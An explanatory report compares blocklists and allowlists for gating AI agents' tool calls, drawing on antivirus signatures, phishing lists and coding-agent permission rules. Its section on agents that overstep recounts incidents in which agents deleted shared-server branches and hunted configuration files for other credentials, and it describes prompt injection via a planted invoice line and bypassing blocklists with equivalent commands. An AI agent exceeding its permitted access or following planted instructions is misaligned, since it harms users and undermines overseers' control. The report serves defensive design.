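# Blocklists and Allowlists for Constraining AI Agents

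## Blocklists, allowlists and the default for what is on neither

A computer system with a blocklist refuses whatever is on the list and permits everything else, while a system with an allowlist permits only what is on the list. Security engineers have used both for decades to control email senders, web addresses, programs and network connections, often under the older names blacklist and whitelist. Some writers call a blocklist a denylist. Developers now use both kinds of list to constrain AI agents.

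An agent here is a language model that acts through tools such as a browser, a file system or an email account. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that calls tools in a loop on a person's behalf. In its example, a user wants a summary of recent emails about an event, saved as a text file, and the agent searches the mailbox, opens messages and writes to the disk. Each of these steps is a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and its arguments, such as the recipient and text of a message or the payee and amount of a payment.

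Before a model's request runs, a program permits it, refuses it or refers it to a person. The field has many names for this program, and this report calls it a gate. The gate is separate from the model, which matters because instructions in a prompt can change what the model attempts but not what the gate permits. Anthropic tells users of its coding agent, Claude Code, that the program enforces the permission rules and the model does not.

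### Two lists over the same actions

Take an office agent at a small firm. It reads mail, searches files, sends messages and pays invoices. Suppose, for now, that everything it could possibly do comes to 40 named actions, and call that set *A*. Ten of them are harmful, such as emptying the archive; call these *H*. The job needs twelve others, *N*. The remaining 18 are neither. (No action here is both harmful and needed. That is false of real offices, and the assumption will have to go.)

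With a blocklist *B*, the remaining risk is the harmful actions that nobody listed (*H* ∖ *B*), and the lost work is the harmless actions that somebody listed (*N* ∩ *B*). With an allowlist *G*, the remaining risk is the harmful actions that somebody listed by mistake (*H* ∩ *G*), and the lost work is the harmless actions that nobody listed (*N* ∖ *G*). Testers call a permitted harmful action a false negative and a refused harmless action a false positive.

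The office manager writes a blocklist of eight actions. Seven are harmful, and the eighth is sending attachments, which looked risky but which the job needs. The agent can still take three harmful actions, including turning on a setting that silently forwards all incoming mail, which the manager hadn't thought of. A colleague instead writes an allowlist of eleven actions. The job needs ten of them, and the eleventh is sharing a folder by public link, which seemed convenient and harmless but is harmful. With this list, the agent can take that one harmful action but can't take two actions that the job needs.

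Invented numbers can't show which list is better, and when the set of actions is fixed and fully known, blocklists and allowlists can enforce the same policies. The 32 actions that the manager's blocklist permits could be written down as an allowlist. Then *G* = *A* ∖ *B*, so *H* ∩ *G* = *H* ∖ *B* and *N* ∖ *G* = *N* ∩ *B*, and the allowlist permits and blocks the same calls as the blocklist. The policies differ only when *A* changes. For example, the mail provider might ship an update with five new actions, one harmful, two that would help with the job and two irrelevant, and nobody edits the lists.

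| Policy | Harmful permitted, before | Needed refused, before | Harmful permitted, after | Needed refused, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist of 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Allowlist of 11 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Allowlist copied from the blocklist (32) | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Before the update, the blocklist and its copy allowed and blocked the same actions. Afterwards, one has a new gap in what it blocks, and staff have made two new complaints about the other. The difference comes entirely from the default, which is what the gate does with an action that is on no list.

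The default also determines what the list's author has to know. A blocklist's author must know *H*, which includes things that other people are still inventing (Marcus Ranum's complaint about antivirus software), while an allowlist's author must know *N*, which the firm can observe because it is the firm's own work. Watching the office agent for a month would produce a decent draft of *N* but reveal little about *H*. *N* can be hard to specify too, because people buy agents partly for tasks they haven't planned, and the more varied the tasks, the more of *A* the allowlist has to cover. Many coding agents work through a shell, a text interface that can run any program on the machine, which makes it impractical to list all of *A*. Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, observe that operating systems ship with a large and growing set of commands whose functions ordinary practitioners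 often don't know.

### Refusal as the default

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, set out eight design principles for machines that many users share. One of them, fail-safe defaults, is to base access on permission rather than exclusion, so that the system refuses by default. They credit this principle to E. Glaser in 1965. Some objects in a large system will get too little thought, so it is safer to refuse access to them.

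They then argue that a mistake in a scheme that grants permission tends to refuse something it should have allowed, and is found quickly because a legitimate user runs into the refusal. A mistake in a scheme that excludes tends to allow something it should have refused, which may never be noticed in normal use.

Wagner's university lecture notes, *Principles for Building Secure Systems*, extend the principle to failures of the mechanism itself. A firewall must actively forward each packet of data, so a crashed firewall forwards nothing. Claude Code does something similar on a smaller scale. When it can't fully parse a command, it asks the user instead of treating the command as harmless.

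The argument about mistakes is strong for entries missing from an allowlist, but weaker than people often assume for wrong entries. The public folder link is on the colleague's allowlist, so the gate refuses nobody, nobody complains, and the error is as easy to miss as a gap in a blocklist. A tight allowlist can also be expected to loosen, because each refusal gives somebody a reason to add an entry, but ordinary work gives nobody a reason to remove one. Saltzer and Schroeder offered the principles as warnings, not as absolute rules.

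Least privilege, another of the eight principles, is a guide to how long an allowlist should be. Every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires, which in the notation above means keeping *G* as close to *N* as possible. Wagner points out that this reduces the expected harm from a failure but not its probability. An office agent without access to the bank account may still mistake a fake invoice for a real one, but it can't pay it.

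Least privilege is hard to apply to agents because "the job" changes with every request. A phone app performs a fixed set of tasks, so its developer can settle the permissions in advance, and an analyst can inspect the code to see whether the app needs them. An agent has no such code, only the user's request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to post a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work, saying that the task is done. Least privilege here means access to that one issue, the right to write in its comment box, and nothing else in the user's account. If the user then wants a summary of the same issue, the agent needs permission to read it but no longer needs permission to write. A standing allowlist has to cover both requests and every other one the user might make, so it is too wide for any single task.

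### Harm is not a set of names

Some actions are needed but sometimes harmful, such as paying invoices. Suppose a firm receives 200 invoices a month and three are fraudulent. A gate that checks only the name of the action must either allow every payment, including the three fraudulent ones, or block them all and leave 197 genuine bills unpaid. Listing actions more carefully won't help, because whether a payment is harmful depends on its arguments, such as the payee and account number.

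Whether a call belongs in *H* can also depend on its context. The agent may send the salary table to the accountant but not to the whole staff. Earlier steps can matter too. A message to an outside address is routine unless the agent has just read a confidential file. *H* is therefore a set of complete calls, each with its arguments and circumstances, and a list of names can only roughly approximate it. A rule that takes these details into account is a specification, such as "pay an invoice if it matches an open purchase order and the account number is the one on file."

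Chen and Lin define a blocklist rule as a test that a command and its arguments either match or don't, and an operation as a change in the state of the machine. Rules about arguments are therefore weak in their own way, because they check how a command is written, while the harm comes from its effect, and many differently written commands have the same effect. For example, if the office gate blocks the "forward" action, the agent can still paste the same text into a new message.

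Allowlists suffer from surface matching too. Anthropic warns that patterns meant to constrain a command's arguments are fragile, such as a rule that should confine a download tool to one website but doesn't match the same request in a slightly different form. With an allowlist, such a mismatch means the user has to answer an extra question, whereas with a blocklist it can let through a command the list was meant to stop.

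### Deny, allow, ask

Most coding agents use both lists and add a third outcome. Chen and Lin describe the common design: a deny list that always overrides the others, an allow list for actions that run without any check, and an ask list that sends everything else to the user or, in newer products, to a language model acting as judge. For the office agent, the firm might deny emptying the archive, allow searching files and have the gate ask about payments.

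The order in which a tool checks its lists affects what an agent can do. Claude Code checks deny rules, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match even if a later rule is more specific, so an allow rule can't make an exception to a deny rule. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, gets the same result by applying the most restrictive matching rule. Docker, whose software also runs agents, checks deny, then allow, then ask. Suppose the firm writes one rule that allows all messages and another that asks before any message to an outside address. Claude Code would ask before sending a message to an outside address, while Docker would send it without asking. *Security Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) makes the general point about Windows file permissions that a mixture of "permit" and "deny" rights is harder to interpret than a plain default of refusal.

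Claude Code also has a default for commands on none of the three lists, and users can change it without editing the rules. In Manual mode, it asks before running an unlisted command, except for a built-in set of read-only commands. In dontAsk mode, it refuses where it would otherwise have asked. In bypassPermissions mode, it runs the command without asking, although deny rules still apply. The same rules file therefore works as an allowlist in dontAsk and as a blocklist in bypassPermissions.

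A single entry can also turn an allowlist into a blocklist. Codex's network rules deny access by default, but OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that a lone asterisk on the allow side admits every public host that no rule denies.

Anthropic also announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that from August 14 new sessions on several subscription plans would by default send actions to an automated classifier instead of to the user. Users had been approving 97% of the requests.

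### Attackers, and agents that overstep

An agent can take a harmful action without any attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* distinguishes four causes: the agent may understand the goal but go further than the user would approve, misjudge what an action will affect, follow instructions planted in a file or web page, or pursue a goal of its own. The company's incident log includes examples of the first kind. One agent, after a vague request to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a codebase), started deleting the copies on the shared server. Another hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials it could use.

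Planted instructions, which security researchers call prompt injection, are the only cause that needs an outsider. For the office agent, this could be a line in a PDF invoice, addressed to the agent, that gives a new account number for a familiar supplier. A gate can't simply forbid the agent to take instructions from what it reads because, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out, agents are supposed to do this. A tool's documentation is an outside text that tells the agent how to behave, and an agent summarizing one GitLab issue may rightly decide to cover a second issue that the first depends on. They distinguish injection from useful adjustment by where the instruction came from and how far it changes the task.

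Accidents follow the agent's habits, so a rule that covers the usual way of writing a deletion will stop most accidental deletions. Anthropic says a deny rule covers the form Claude usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program." An adaptive adversary, who knows the defense and changes the attack to suit, needs to find only one form that the rule leaves out. Chen and Lin assume an attacker who has read the entire list, which is realistic because many projects store the list in the same repository as their code.

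Trajectory Labs, a firm that Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's comparable mode. This is a good result for the Claude models, but the attacks had been optimized against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and weren't adapted to any of the systems tested. Anthropic's latest models let through only 0.09% even with no gate, so the gate had almost nothing left to catch. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about agent security, distinguishes accidental damage from injection in discussing the same announcement, and he worries more about injection.

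### Three measures of a bypass

Saltzer and Schroeder considered a measure called the work factor, which compares the effort needed to get around a mechanism with the attacker's resources. One can calculate it for passwords, but they thought this wasn't possible for many protection mechanisms, because an attacker can get in only indirectly, for instance by waiting for a hardware failure or searching for an implementation error, and it is very difficult to estimate reliably how long that takes. It is easier to count bypasses after testers or attackers have found them, and three quantities are useful for that.

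Bypass share is the fraction of tested lists, or of tested attacks, for which someone found a way past the defense. Chen and Lin collected 1,709 blocklists from public coding projects and checked them against seven kinds of file operation, such as reading or deleting. Depending on the operation, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists that tried to block it left open at least one other command with the same effect. A language model proposed the candidate commands, and a trial run in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, confirmed that the reported bypasses work. The true shares may be higher, because the model will have missed some bypasses. These figures measure the share of lists rather than of attacks, so a list with one obscure gap counts the same as a list with two hundred.

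Detection lag is the time between the first use of a harmful item and its appearance on a blocklist. If a fake supplier's web domain goes live on Monday at noon and is added to the blocklist on Wednesday at noon, the lag is two days, during which the blocklist gives no protection against it. An allowlist has no such lag because the fake domain was never on it, but a new genuine supplier has to wait to be added.

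Repair cost is the work needed to close a bypass, which ranges from adding one entry to a redesign. Chen and Lin found that list owners would have to add an average of 217 commands to block file reading completely on a standard Linux installation. Some of those commands are also used for ordinary work, which is apparently why they had been left off, and blocking each of these adds to *N* ∩ *B*.

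## Antivirus signatures and the argument against listing what is bad

Traditional antivirus software lets a program run unless it matches an entry on the vendor's list of malware (harmful software, including viruses), so vendors must add entries every day as new malware appears. They employ analysts to write the entries, and they collect samples from millions of computers. This makes antivirus a favorable test of blocklists, since someone who writes a list of forbidden commands for a coding agent usually has no such analysts or samples.

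### How a signature works

Vendors call an entry on the list a signature. To make one, an analyst looks in a captured sample for a sequence of bytes that doesn't occur in ordinary programs. The vendor sends this sequence to customers in an update, and the scanner on each customer's computer searches files for it before they open. In Cohen's *Computer Viruses* (1987), an example virus writes "1234567" as the first line of every program it infects, so a modified run command can check for that line and refuse to start infected programs. This check misses a version of the virus whose mark differs by one digit.

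A signature can also be a hash, a short number computed from the whole file. Two different files almost never have the same hash, so hashes cause few false positives. But changing a single byte of the file produces a completely different hash (Oberheide, Cooke and Jahanian, 2008, *CloudAV*). A byte sequence still matches when other parts of the file change. A shorter sequence still matches after more changes, but is also more likely to appear in a harmless program.

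Polymorphic malware changes its form with each copy but keeps its effect. Cohen described a virus that inserts random, irrelevant statements between its functional ones. If there are 20 places where the virus may or may not insert something, it has 2²⁰ possible forms, about a million, before counting the choice of what to insert. Later virus writers encrypted most of the virus with a different key in each copy, which left only a short decryption routine for a scanner to match, and then began to vary that routine too. Agent blocklists have the same weakness as signature scanners, because commands that look different can do the same thing.

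### Ranum's argument

Marcus Ranum, an early designer of firewalls, thought the whole approach was a mistake. Ranum (2005), in *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*, called it "enumerating badness." Put as premises, his argument is roughly this:

1. Harmful programs far outnumber the programs that any one person needs.
2. New harmful programs are cheap to make and keep coming.
3. A vendor can list a harmful program only after somebody has used it.
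4. Until the vendor lists it, the computer lets it run.

Ranum had about 30 legitimate applications on his machine, while a typical antivirus package of the time could detect more than 75,000 viruses. Between 200 and 700 new threats appeared each month, according to industry estimates he cites. He concludes that people should list the programs they need and let nothing else run.

The figure of 75,000 covers all the malware in the world, while the 30 covers only the software on one computer. A vendor writes the malware list once and sells it to everybody, but somebody has to write a separate list of allowed software for each person or firm. Thirty is also low for an organization. Oberheide and colleagues logged about 615,000 launches of 1,300 distinct programs in a month on 50 computers in a university lab. (Students compiling their coursework inflated the number of programs, because each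 compilation produces a new one.) Still, 1,300 is far less than 75,000, so Ranum's premise holds.

The argument against listing what is bad is weaker when only new files are considered. Webroot (2018), a security vendor, reported that 2% of the never-before-seen files on its customers' computers in 2017 were malware. A strict allowlist would have blocked the harmless majority too, until somebody approved each file. But Webroot's customers encountered hundreds of millions of new executable files a year, so even 2% amounts to millions of malicious files.

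New malware takes little work to make. Cohen finished the first experimental virus in November 1983 after eight hours of expert work, and a polymorphic virus produces its variants automatically. But variants that share an effect often share other features, so a vendor may not need an entry for each. ITWeb's *The evolution of malware prevention* (2023), an article promoting Microsoft's products, says that each sample a Microsoft expert analyzes leads to protection against another 4,500 on average. This is a seller's figure, and the protection comes from machine learning, not traditional signatures, but it suggests that analysts have to understand far fewer things than there are malicious files.

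Vendors can also sometimes find a threat before it reaches a customer. The samples in the CloudAV study came partly from decoy computers called honeypots and from email addresses that exist only to attract spam. Even when a threat reaches a customer first, listing it afterward can still protect the next customer. The importance of Ranum's third premise therefore depends on how often a threat reaches more than one customer, which Microsoft later measured.

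The last premise is a choice of default, and Ranum gives an example of the opposite choice. A client with a banking website planned to divert known attacks from its server. Ranum persuaded the client to list every correctly formed address on the site and divert all other requests, and he reports that the site held up well. This is good evidence for allowlists where the owner has built everything that belongs on the list. An office computer is a harder case because its users keep finding new things to do with it.

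Daniel Miessler, a security writer, accepted the principle when the essay came out but thought it useless to ordinary administrators. He replied that they maintain systems other people wrote and barely have the power to get patches installed. Ranum had already addressed a similar objection from executives, who tell him their networks are too complicated for anybody to know every application. His answer is that a chief technology officer without even a vague idea of what is running can't plan for capacity or disasters. That may be true, but an allowlist requires more than the vague idea that is enough for planning, because it blocks whatever its author forgot. Ranum's answer also doesn't help Miessler's administrators, who may know exactly what is running but have no authority to forbid any of it.

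Gary McGraw, a software security consultant who took Ranum's side in November 2005, conceded that allowlisting needs "a solid handle on what people actually need to do." He thought this was less unusual than it sounds, since banks let tellers carry out only a small set of transactions, and nobody gives a receptionist a list of forbidden acts such as signing merger papers. The programmer Jeff Atwood, in a blog post also titled *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*, took the milder view that a blocklist is acceptable for spot fixes but fatally flawed as the main defense.

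### Cohen's proof

Cohen proved that no program can always tell whether another program is a virus by examining it, so a perfect detector cannot replace the list of known viruses. He defines a virus as a program that can infect other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself, possibly a changed copy. The proof assumes that a perfect detector exists and derives a contradiction.

1. Let *D* be the perfect detector. Given the text of any program, it always finishes, and it outputs "virus" if the program infects others and "clean" if it doesn't.
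2. Since *D* is itself a program, somebody can put a copy of it inside another program. Call the new program *C*.
3. *C* begins by running *D* on *C*'s own text. If the output is "virus," *C* infects nothing. If the output is "clean," *C* infects another program.
4. Suppose *D* outputs "virus" for *C*. Then *C* infects nothing, so it isn't a virus, and *D* is wrong.
5. Suppose *D* outputs "clean." Then *C* infects another program, so it is a virus, and *D* is wrong again.
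6. By assumption *D* must output one or the other, and it must be right. It can't be, so *D* doesn't exist.

*C* infects if and only if *D*(*C*) = clean, but a correct *D* outputs "clean" if and only if *C* does not infect. A yes-or-no problem is undecidable when no program can answer it correctly for every input.

Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, gives a second proof that avoids *C*, which may seem contrived because nobody needs a program that consults an antivirus scanner about itself. The proof relies on Alan Turing's result from the 1930s that no program can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Evans takes any program *P* and redirects everything it writes to temporary copies of files, so that *P* can't infect anything, then adds an instruction to infect a real file once *P* has finished. The combined program is a virus exactly when *P*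 stops, so a perfect virus detector would solve Turing's problem, which is impossible. Evans adds that no program can answer any non-trivial question about what programs do for every program, a result known as Rice's theorem.

### What the proof leaves open

Cohen's theorem means that every detector gets at least one program wrong, not that a single virus gets past every detector. Cohen says that each virus has some scheme that can detect it, and each scheme has some virus that can get around it. However, Diomidis Spinellis cites later work on viruses that evolve to contain the detection program and that no error-free algorithm can detect.

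A false positive also counts as getting a program wrong. As Evans points out, a detector that outputs "virus" for everything never misses a virus. Such a detector would be useless, but an imperfect detector can be much better than that. A false positive on *C* doesn't matter, because *C* then does no harm and nobody needed it. The theorem gives no error rate for the programs that people actually encounter. Cohen proposed accepting errors of both kinds and flagging behavior that is rare in normal use, but he warned that an attacker who knew the threshold could stay below it.

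The proofs also assume a computer with unlimited memory. On a real machine, one could in principle simulate a program until it stopped or returned to an earlier state. This is impractical because a computer with only 16 kilobytes of memory has 2¹³¹⁰⁷² possible states, a number with more than 39,000 digits.

The theorem alone is not an argument for allowlists. A program that could certify any given program as safe from infection would be *D* with its two outputs swapped, so the same proof rules it out. An allowlist avoids the problem at the gate, which only has to check whether a program is on the list. Whoever adds the entries must still judge whether each program is safe, and has no general method for doing so, but can reject anything doubtful.

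Even a carefully chosen allowlist entry can do harm with the wrong input. Cohen's example is a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. A compiler meets his definition of a virus when the code it receives is a new version of itself. One solution is to permit only very limited functions. A system that can only display files can't spread a virus, Cohen notes, but nobody could develop software on it.

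A gate can also judge a program by what it tries to do as it runs. Evans mentions detectors that watch a running program and interrupt it, and sees no theoretical reason why they couldn't be perfect. He says the difficulty is defining harmful behavior precisely without also blocking useful behavior. Cohen had argued that detection by behavior is undecidable too, because viruses use the same system services as legitimate programs. Evans seems to assume that somebody has already defined the forbidden effects, while Cohen seems to want the detector to distinguish legitimate from illegitimate uses of the same service. A gate for an AI agent is closer to Evans's case, since it checks each call before it runs and doesn't have to predict the agent's whole future. But it still needs a definition of harm, and for something like a fraudulent invoice, the main difficulty is writing that definition.

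### How late the signatures came

Oberheide and colleagues tested how well the scanning engines of ten antivirus products detected 7,220 malware samples, which a security company had collected over the year to November 2007. They updated the engines' signatures the day after the collection ended and then left them unchanged. The engines were much worse at detecting recent samples, which were the ones people were most likely to encounter.

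| Share of samples detected | Last 3 months | Last month | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky | 89.2% | 84.0% | 78.5% |
| Avast | 62.7% | 45.8% | 39.6% |
| Average for one engine | 73.9% | 63.1% | 59.6% |
| All ten engines together | 96.7% | 95.0% | 94.4% |

On average, a single engine detected 82% of the full year's samples but only 52% of those that were one day old. With all ten engines combined, detection fell only from 98% to 88%. Evidently, one vendor's list often had an entry that another's lacked.

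The study also reports that one engine, McAfee's, took an average of 48 days to detect a new threat, based on a year of its weekly signature files. That average covers only the 5,147 samples that McAfee detected during the year and leaves out the 2,073 (29%) that it didn't. The team also measured the lag from when each sample entered the collection, which may have been some time after its first use. McAfee's true detection lag in 2007 was therefore probably longer than 48 days.

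A system that uses ten antivirus engines is exposed to the false positives of all ten. The team collected 12 harmless files, including printer drivers, that at least one engine had wrongly flagged. A rule that blocked a file whenever any engine flagged it would have blocked all 12 and caught 97.7% of the malware. Requiring four engines to flag a file would have allowed all 12 and still caught 93.9%. The team also noted that vendors could take weeks to correct a false positive, whereas an administrator could add the file to the network's allowlist in minutes.

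Better signatures wouldn't have settled every case. Several engines flagged PsExec, a tool that both administrators and intruders use to run commands on another computer. The team judged this use legitimate partly because the user was a known network administrator and the command wasn't obviously malicious. An intruder could have used the identical file, so the file alone couldn't show whether the use was legitimate.

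In *Scalable Telemetry Classification for Automated Malware Detection*, Stokes, Platt and colleagues (2012) used a much larger Microsoft dataset, with reports from 50 million computers, to estimate that signatures had detected 82.8% of malicious files. That is close to the CloudAV average for one engine over a full year. They estimated the missed files with a classifier, a program trained to sort files into malicious and harmless, so the result depends on the classifier's accuracy.

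By 2017, there was little use in listing individual malware files. Microsoft's *Windows Defender Antivirus cloud protection service* (2017) reports that about 96% of the malware files its antivirus software detected and blocked appeared only once, on a single computer. A signature that matches only one of those files protects nobody, because the file will not appear again. In 2018, Microsoft described the 96% as polymorphic malware. Its 2017 post also mentions targeted attacks, and a file made for one victim may appear only once without being polymorphic.

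The figure makes signatures look worse than they were, because it counts files rather than encounters. In Microsoft data presented in a conference talk, *Stuck Between a ROC and a Hard Place* (Stewart, 2017), threats seen only once accounted for 55% of encounters, and threats seen more than 1,000 times accounted for 26%. Signatures work best against these widespread threats, because what the vendor learns from the first few victims can protect the rest. Even if updated instantly, a list of exact matches could have stopped at most 45% of encounters, and slightly less in practice, because the first encounter with each repeated threat would get through. These figures exclude malware that Microsoft never detected.

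Blocking every rare file wouldn't have worked either, because harmless files can be just as rare, like the programs students compiled in the CloudAV lab.

### What vendors added

Microsoft came to agree with Ranum that signatures couldn't keep up, but it kept the default he objected to, which is to allow any program not listed as bad. Vendors found other ways to judge unlisted programs. Heuristics check for suspicious features and can cover a whole family of malware. Behavioral monitoring tracks what a program does as it runs and can stop it partway. If a file remains doubtful, the antivirus software can also query machine learning models on the vendor's servers, a method usually called cloud protection.

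Microsoft's 2017 post describes how this system handled one file. On April 20, a customer downloaded a file disguised as a font for the Chrome browser. It was a new variant of ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment. The scanner had no signature for the file but flagged it as suspicious, so it locked the file and queried Microsoft's servers, which requested a copy. A classifier put the chance that the file was malicious above 95%, and the servers created a signature and sent it back. The scanner removed the file eight seconds after the first query.

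Eight seconds is a great improvement on 48 days, but it comes from one success that the vendor chose to publish. The scanner also still lets most files run by default. It locks only files that already look suspicious, and it lets those run too if no answer arrives within ten seconds, unless an administrator has set a longer limit of up to a minute. The system depends on a company that watches hundreds of millions of computers and can update them at once. A blocklist in an agent's configuration file has no such support, so its detection lag lasts until its owner hears of a bypass and edits the file.

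Current antivirus products do well in independent tests. AV-Comparatives' *Consumer Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026* (2026) covered 20 products, checked whether each threat could alter the test computer, and counted false alarms. Seven products received the highest award. According to a MalwareTips forum discussion, *AV-Comparatives Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026* (2026), Microsoft Defender blocked 99% of the 400 test cases with no false alarms, and ESET blocked 98.5% with two. J-Stories' *Independent testing shows which business security products actually hold up* (2026) reports that 15 of 16 business products met the laboratory's standard in July. That standard requires at least 90% protection and no false alarms on business software.

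AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Tests* also give some idea of how much each layer contributes, because testers run any samples the scanner missed so that behavioral protection can act. A second MalwareTips discussion, *AV-Comparatives Consumer Malware Protection Test March 2026* (2026), quotes the figures for Panda, which depends unusually heavily on the cloud. Its scanner detected 56.1% of samples offline and 88.2% online, and protection reached 99.17% once the testers ran the remaining files. Panda also raised 54 false alarms. AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test March 2026* (2026) explains that products may raise more false alarms offline because they can't reach the vendor's cloud allowlist of clean files. So even antivirus software, the standard example of a blocklist, now relies partly on an allowlist.

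These tests use threats that the laboratory found on the web, and AV-Comparatives' *Real-World Protection Test Feb-Mar 2026* (2026) cautions that even a perfect score covers only the widespread samples in the test. An adaptive adversary can install the same product and keep changing a file until the product no longer blocks it. A 99% score against malware already in circulation is little help in estimating how long that would take.

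## Lists of words and web addresses

An attacker can get past a list of web addresses with a new address, which costs a few dollars or nothing, and past a list of forbidden words with a new spelling. Getting past antivirus software is harder, because the attacker has to alter a program and check that it still works. Companies run word and address lists for millions of users, so researchers have been able to measure how quickly the entries go out of date and how much harmless material they block.

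### How a phishing list works

A phishing site imitates a trusted business, such as a bank or delivery company, so that visitors will type in their passwords or card numbers. The operator of a blocklist collects suspicious addresses, checks what each one leads to and adds the confirmed phishing sites to the list. Phishers interfere with these checks by cloaking their sites, which means showing a harmless page or an error message to any visitor that looks like a security company's program. Cloaking is the norm among modern phishing sites, according to *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020).

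Chrome, Safari and Firefox all use Google Safe Browsing, a list of hashed web addresses. An entry can cover one page or a whole site, because the browser hashes both the page's full address and shortened forms of it. For shop.example.com/login, the shortened forms include example.com.

In the older method, which Google's *Local List Mode* describes, the browser keeps the beginnings of the listed hashes on the device and contacts Google only if one of them matches. The newer method, in Google's *Real Time Mode*, works like this:

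1. The browser looks for the address in a stored collection of sites that are probably harmless. If the address is there, the browser uses the older method.
2. Otherwise, it sends Google the first four bytes of each hash.
3. Google returns every full hash on its list that begins with those bytes.
4. If one of them matches, the browser warns the user. If none does, the page opens.

Four bytes have about 4.3 billion possible values, far fewer than the number of possible addresses, so Google can't determine from them exactly which page the person is visiting. If Google's server doesn't respond, the browser uses its local list.

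### Sites that vanish within hours

*7 Days Later* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) followed 286,237 phishing addresses over five months. The addresses came from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body that pools reports from banks, internet providers and security firms. A program revisited each address every 30 minutes until the page failed to load three times in a row. Half of the sites were gone within 5.46 hours of appearing in the reports, but the average was 54 hours because a minority lasted for weeks. Sites imitating the US Postal Service had a median life of 1.76 hours, compared with 8.68 hours for those imitating Facebook.

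Google's list contained 18.4% of the addresses. Google took an average of 4.53 days to list them, but the median was 5.80 hours, so a small number of very late entries account for most of that average. The study also reports that 83.93% of sites disappeared before Google listed them, but it defines this figure inconsistently. One passage defines it as the share of sites that went offline in less than the average listing time of 4.53 days, and another as the share of Google's listings that came after the site had gone. These differ because a site that went offline after three days would count under the first definition even if Google had listed it within an hour.

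The sites that Google missed had a median life of 2.67 hours, compared with 7.86 hours for those it listed. Google had less time to find them, and listing them would have protected fewer people.

Phishers also make their addresses easy to replace. They often send out an address that forwards visitors to the phishing page at another address. One campaign aimed at Instagram users changed the forwarding target nine times in 24 hours. Lee and colleagues identified 1,994 groups of addresses connected by forwarding. Google had detected 189 of these groups, but its list included the final destination for only 29 of them. When a list includes only the forwarding address, the phisher can send out a new one and keep the page.

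The 18.4% doesn't measure how much phishing Google catches, because all the addresses came from the APWG. Google isn't a member, so its list may contain many phishing sites that the APWG doesn't know about. The team compared hashes, and if it hashed only complete addresses, it would have missed entries that block a whole site. None of the 286,237 addresses matched PhishTank, a well-known public list, which suggests that the matching was partly at fault.

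The study's evidence that changing a page's appearance helps it evade detection is weaker than it looks. Sites that changed their appearance more than 100 times had a median life of 17 days, compared with 1.93 hours for those that changed once. But the program checked sites only every half hour, so it couldn't have counted 100 changes on any site that lasted less than 50 hours.

### From the first victim to the last

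Detection lag begins with a phishing site's first victim, so a study that starts when somebody reports the site can't measure it. Oest and colleagues found a way to observe that first visit. Many phishing pages load logos and other files from the company they imitate, or send victims to its real site afterward, so the company's servers record the visits. The team worked with one large financial company and studied visits to 404,628 phishing addresses over the year ending in September 2019.

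On average, 21 hours passed between the first victim's visit and the last, counting as victims only people whose accounts an attacker later entered or used for fraud. Security organizations detected the site almost nine hours after the first visit, by which time 62.73% of the victims had visited it. A warning shown in every browser at the moment of detection could therefore have protected little more than a third of them.

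The warnings worked well once they arrived. An hour after detection, phishing attacks were 71.51% as effective as just before it, and after two hours they were 43.55% as effective. From the seventh hour onward, the figure stayed below 10%. This is good evidence that people heed the warnings and that the list's main weakness was its delay. However, the study covers only one brand, and only the phishing sites that contacted the company's servers, about 39% of the known sites imitating it. Lee and colleagues cite later work in which most phishing sites didn't load such files.

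### Checking the list in real time

Browsers used to download updates to Google's list every 30 to 60 minutes. Google (2024) reported that most unsafe sites exist for less than ten minutes, so many had disappeared before browsers received the entries for them. Google's figure is far below the 5.46 hours in *7 Days Later*, probably because the APWG's sites had survived long enough for somebody to report them. It also includes other kinds of unsafe sites.

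Google responded by letting Chrome check the list on its server. It expected this to block 25% more phishing attempts, according to 9to5Google. The change removes the delay before a new entry reaches the browser, but it doesn't help Google find unsafe sites sooner. Google acknowledges that the standard mode protects only against sites it has already confirmed as unsafe. An optional mode called Enhanced protection also uses machine learning to judge pages that aren't on any list.

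In *ReDence*, Kaur, Horáček and colleagues (2026) tested Chrome's Enhanced protection in October 2026. They monitored a public log of newly certified websites, ran their own AI detector on about 553,000 of them and confirmed by hand that 4,042 were scams. When the detector found these scams, Chrome showed warnings for 16.3% of them, and Chrome and three competing products together caught 27.5%. The team reported all of them, and within seven days Chrome showed warnings for 33.0%.

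These are hard tests for a browser, because the team checked each site almost as soon as it found it, and the sample contained only sites that the team's own detector could recognize. Most were also fake shops, sham investments and invented jobs, which may never ask for a password, rather than phishing in the usual sense. Of the 934 sites that did try to steal login details, 61.2% were caught by at least one of the four products, compared with 17.4% of the others. Blocklists therefore work considerably better on the problem they were built for than the overall figure suggests, though they still missed more than a third of new phishing sites.

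The same paper includes a direct test of surface matching on 1,551 scam sites and 1,500 harmless ones. URLNet, a program that classifies a site using only the text of its address, detected 19% of the scams. Kaur and colleagues' detector caught 98%. It opens the site, follows links, fills in forms with invented details and searches the web to check the site's claims about its owner. This typically takes 43.8 seconds, compared with 1.2 for URLNet. Few people would wait that long for a page to open, but an office agent could wait that long before paying a new supplier.

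### Respelled hashtags

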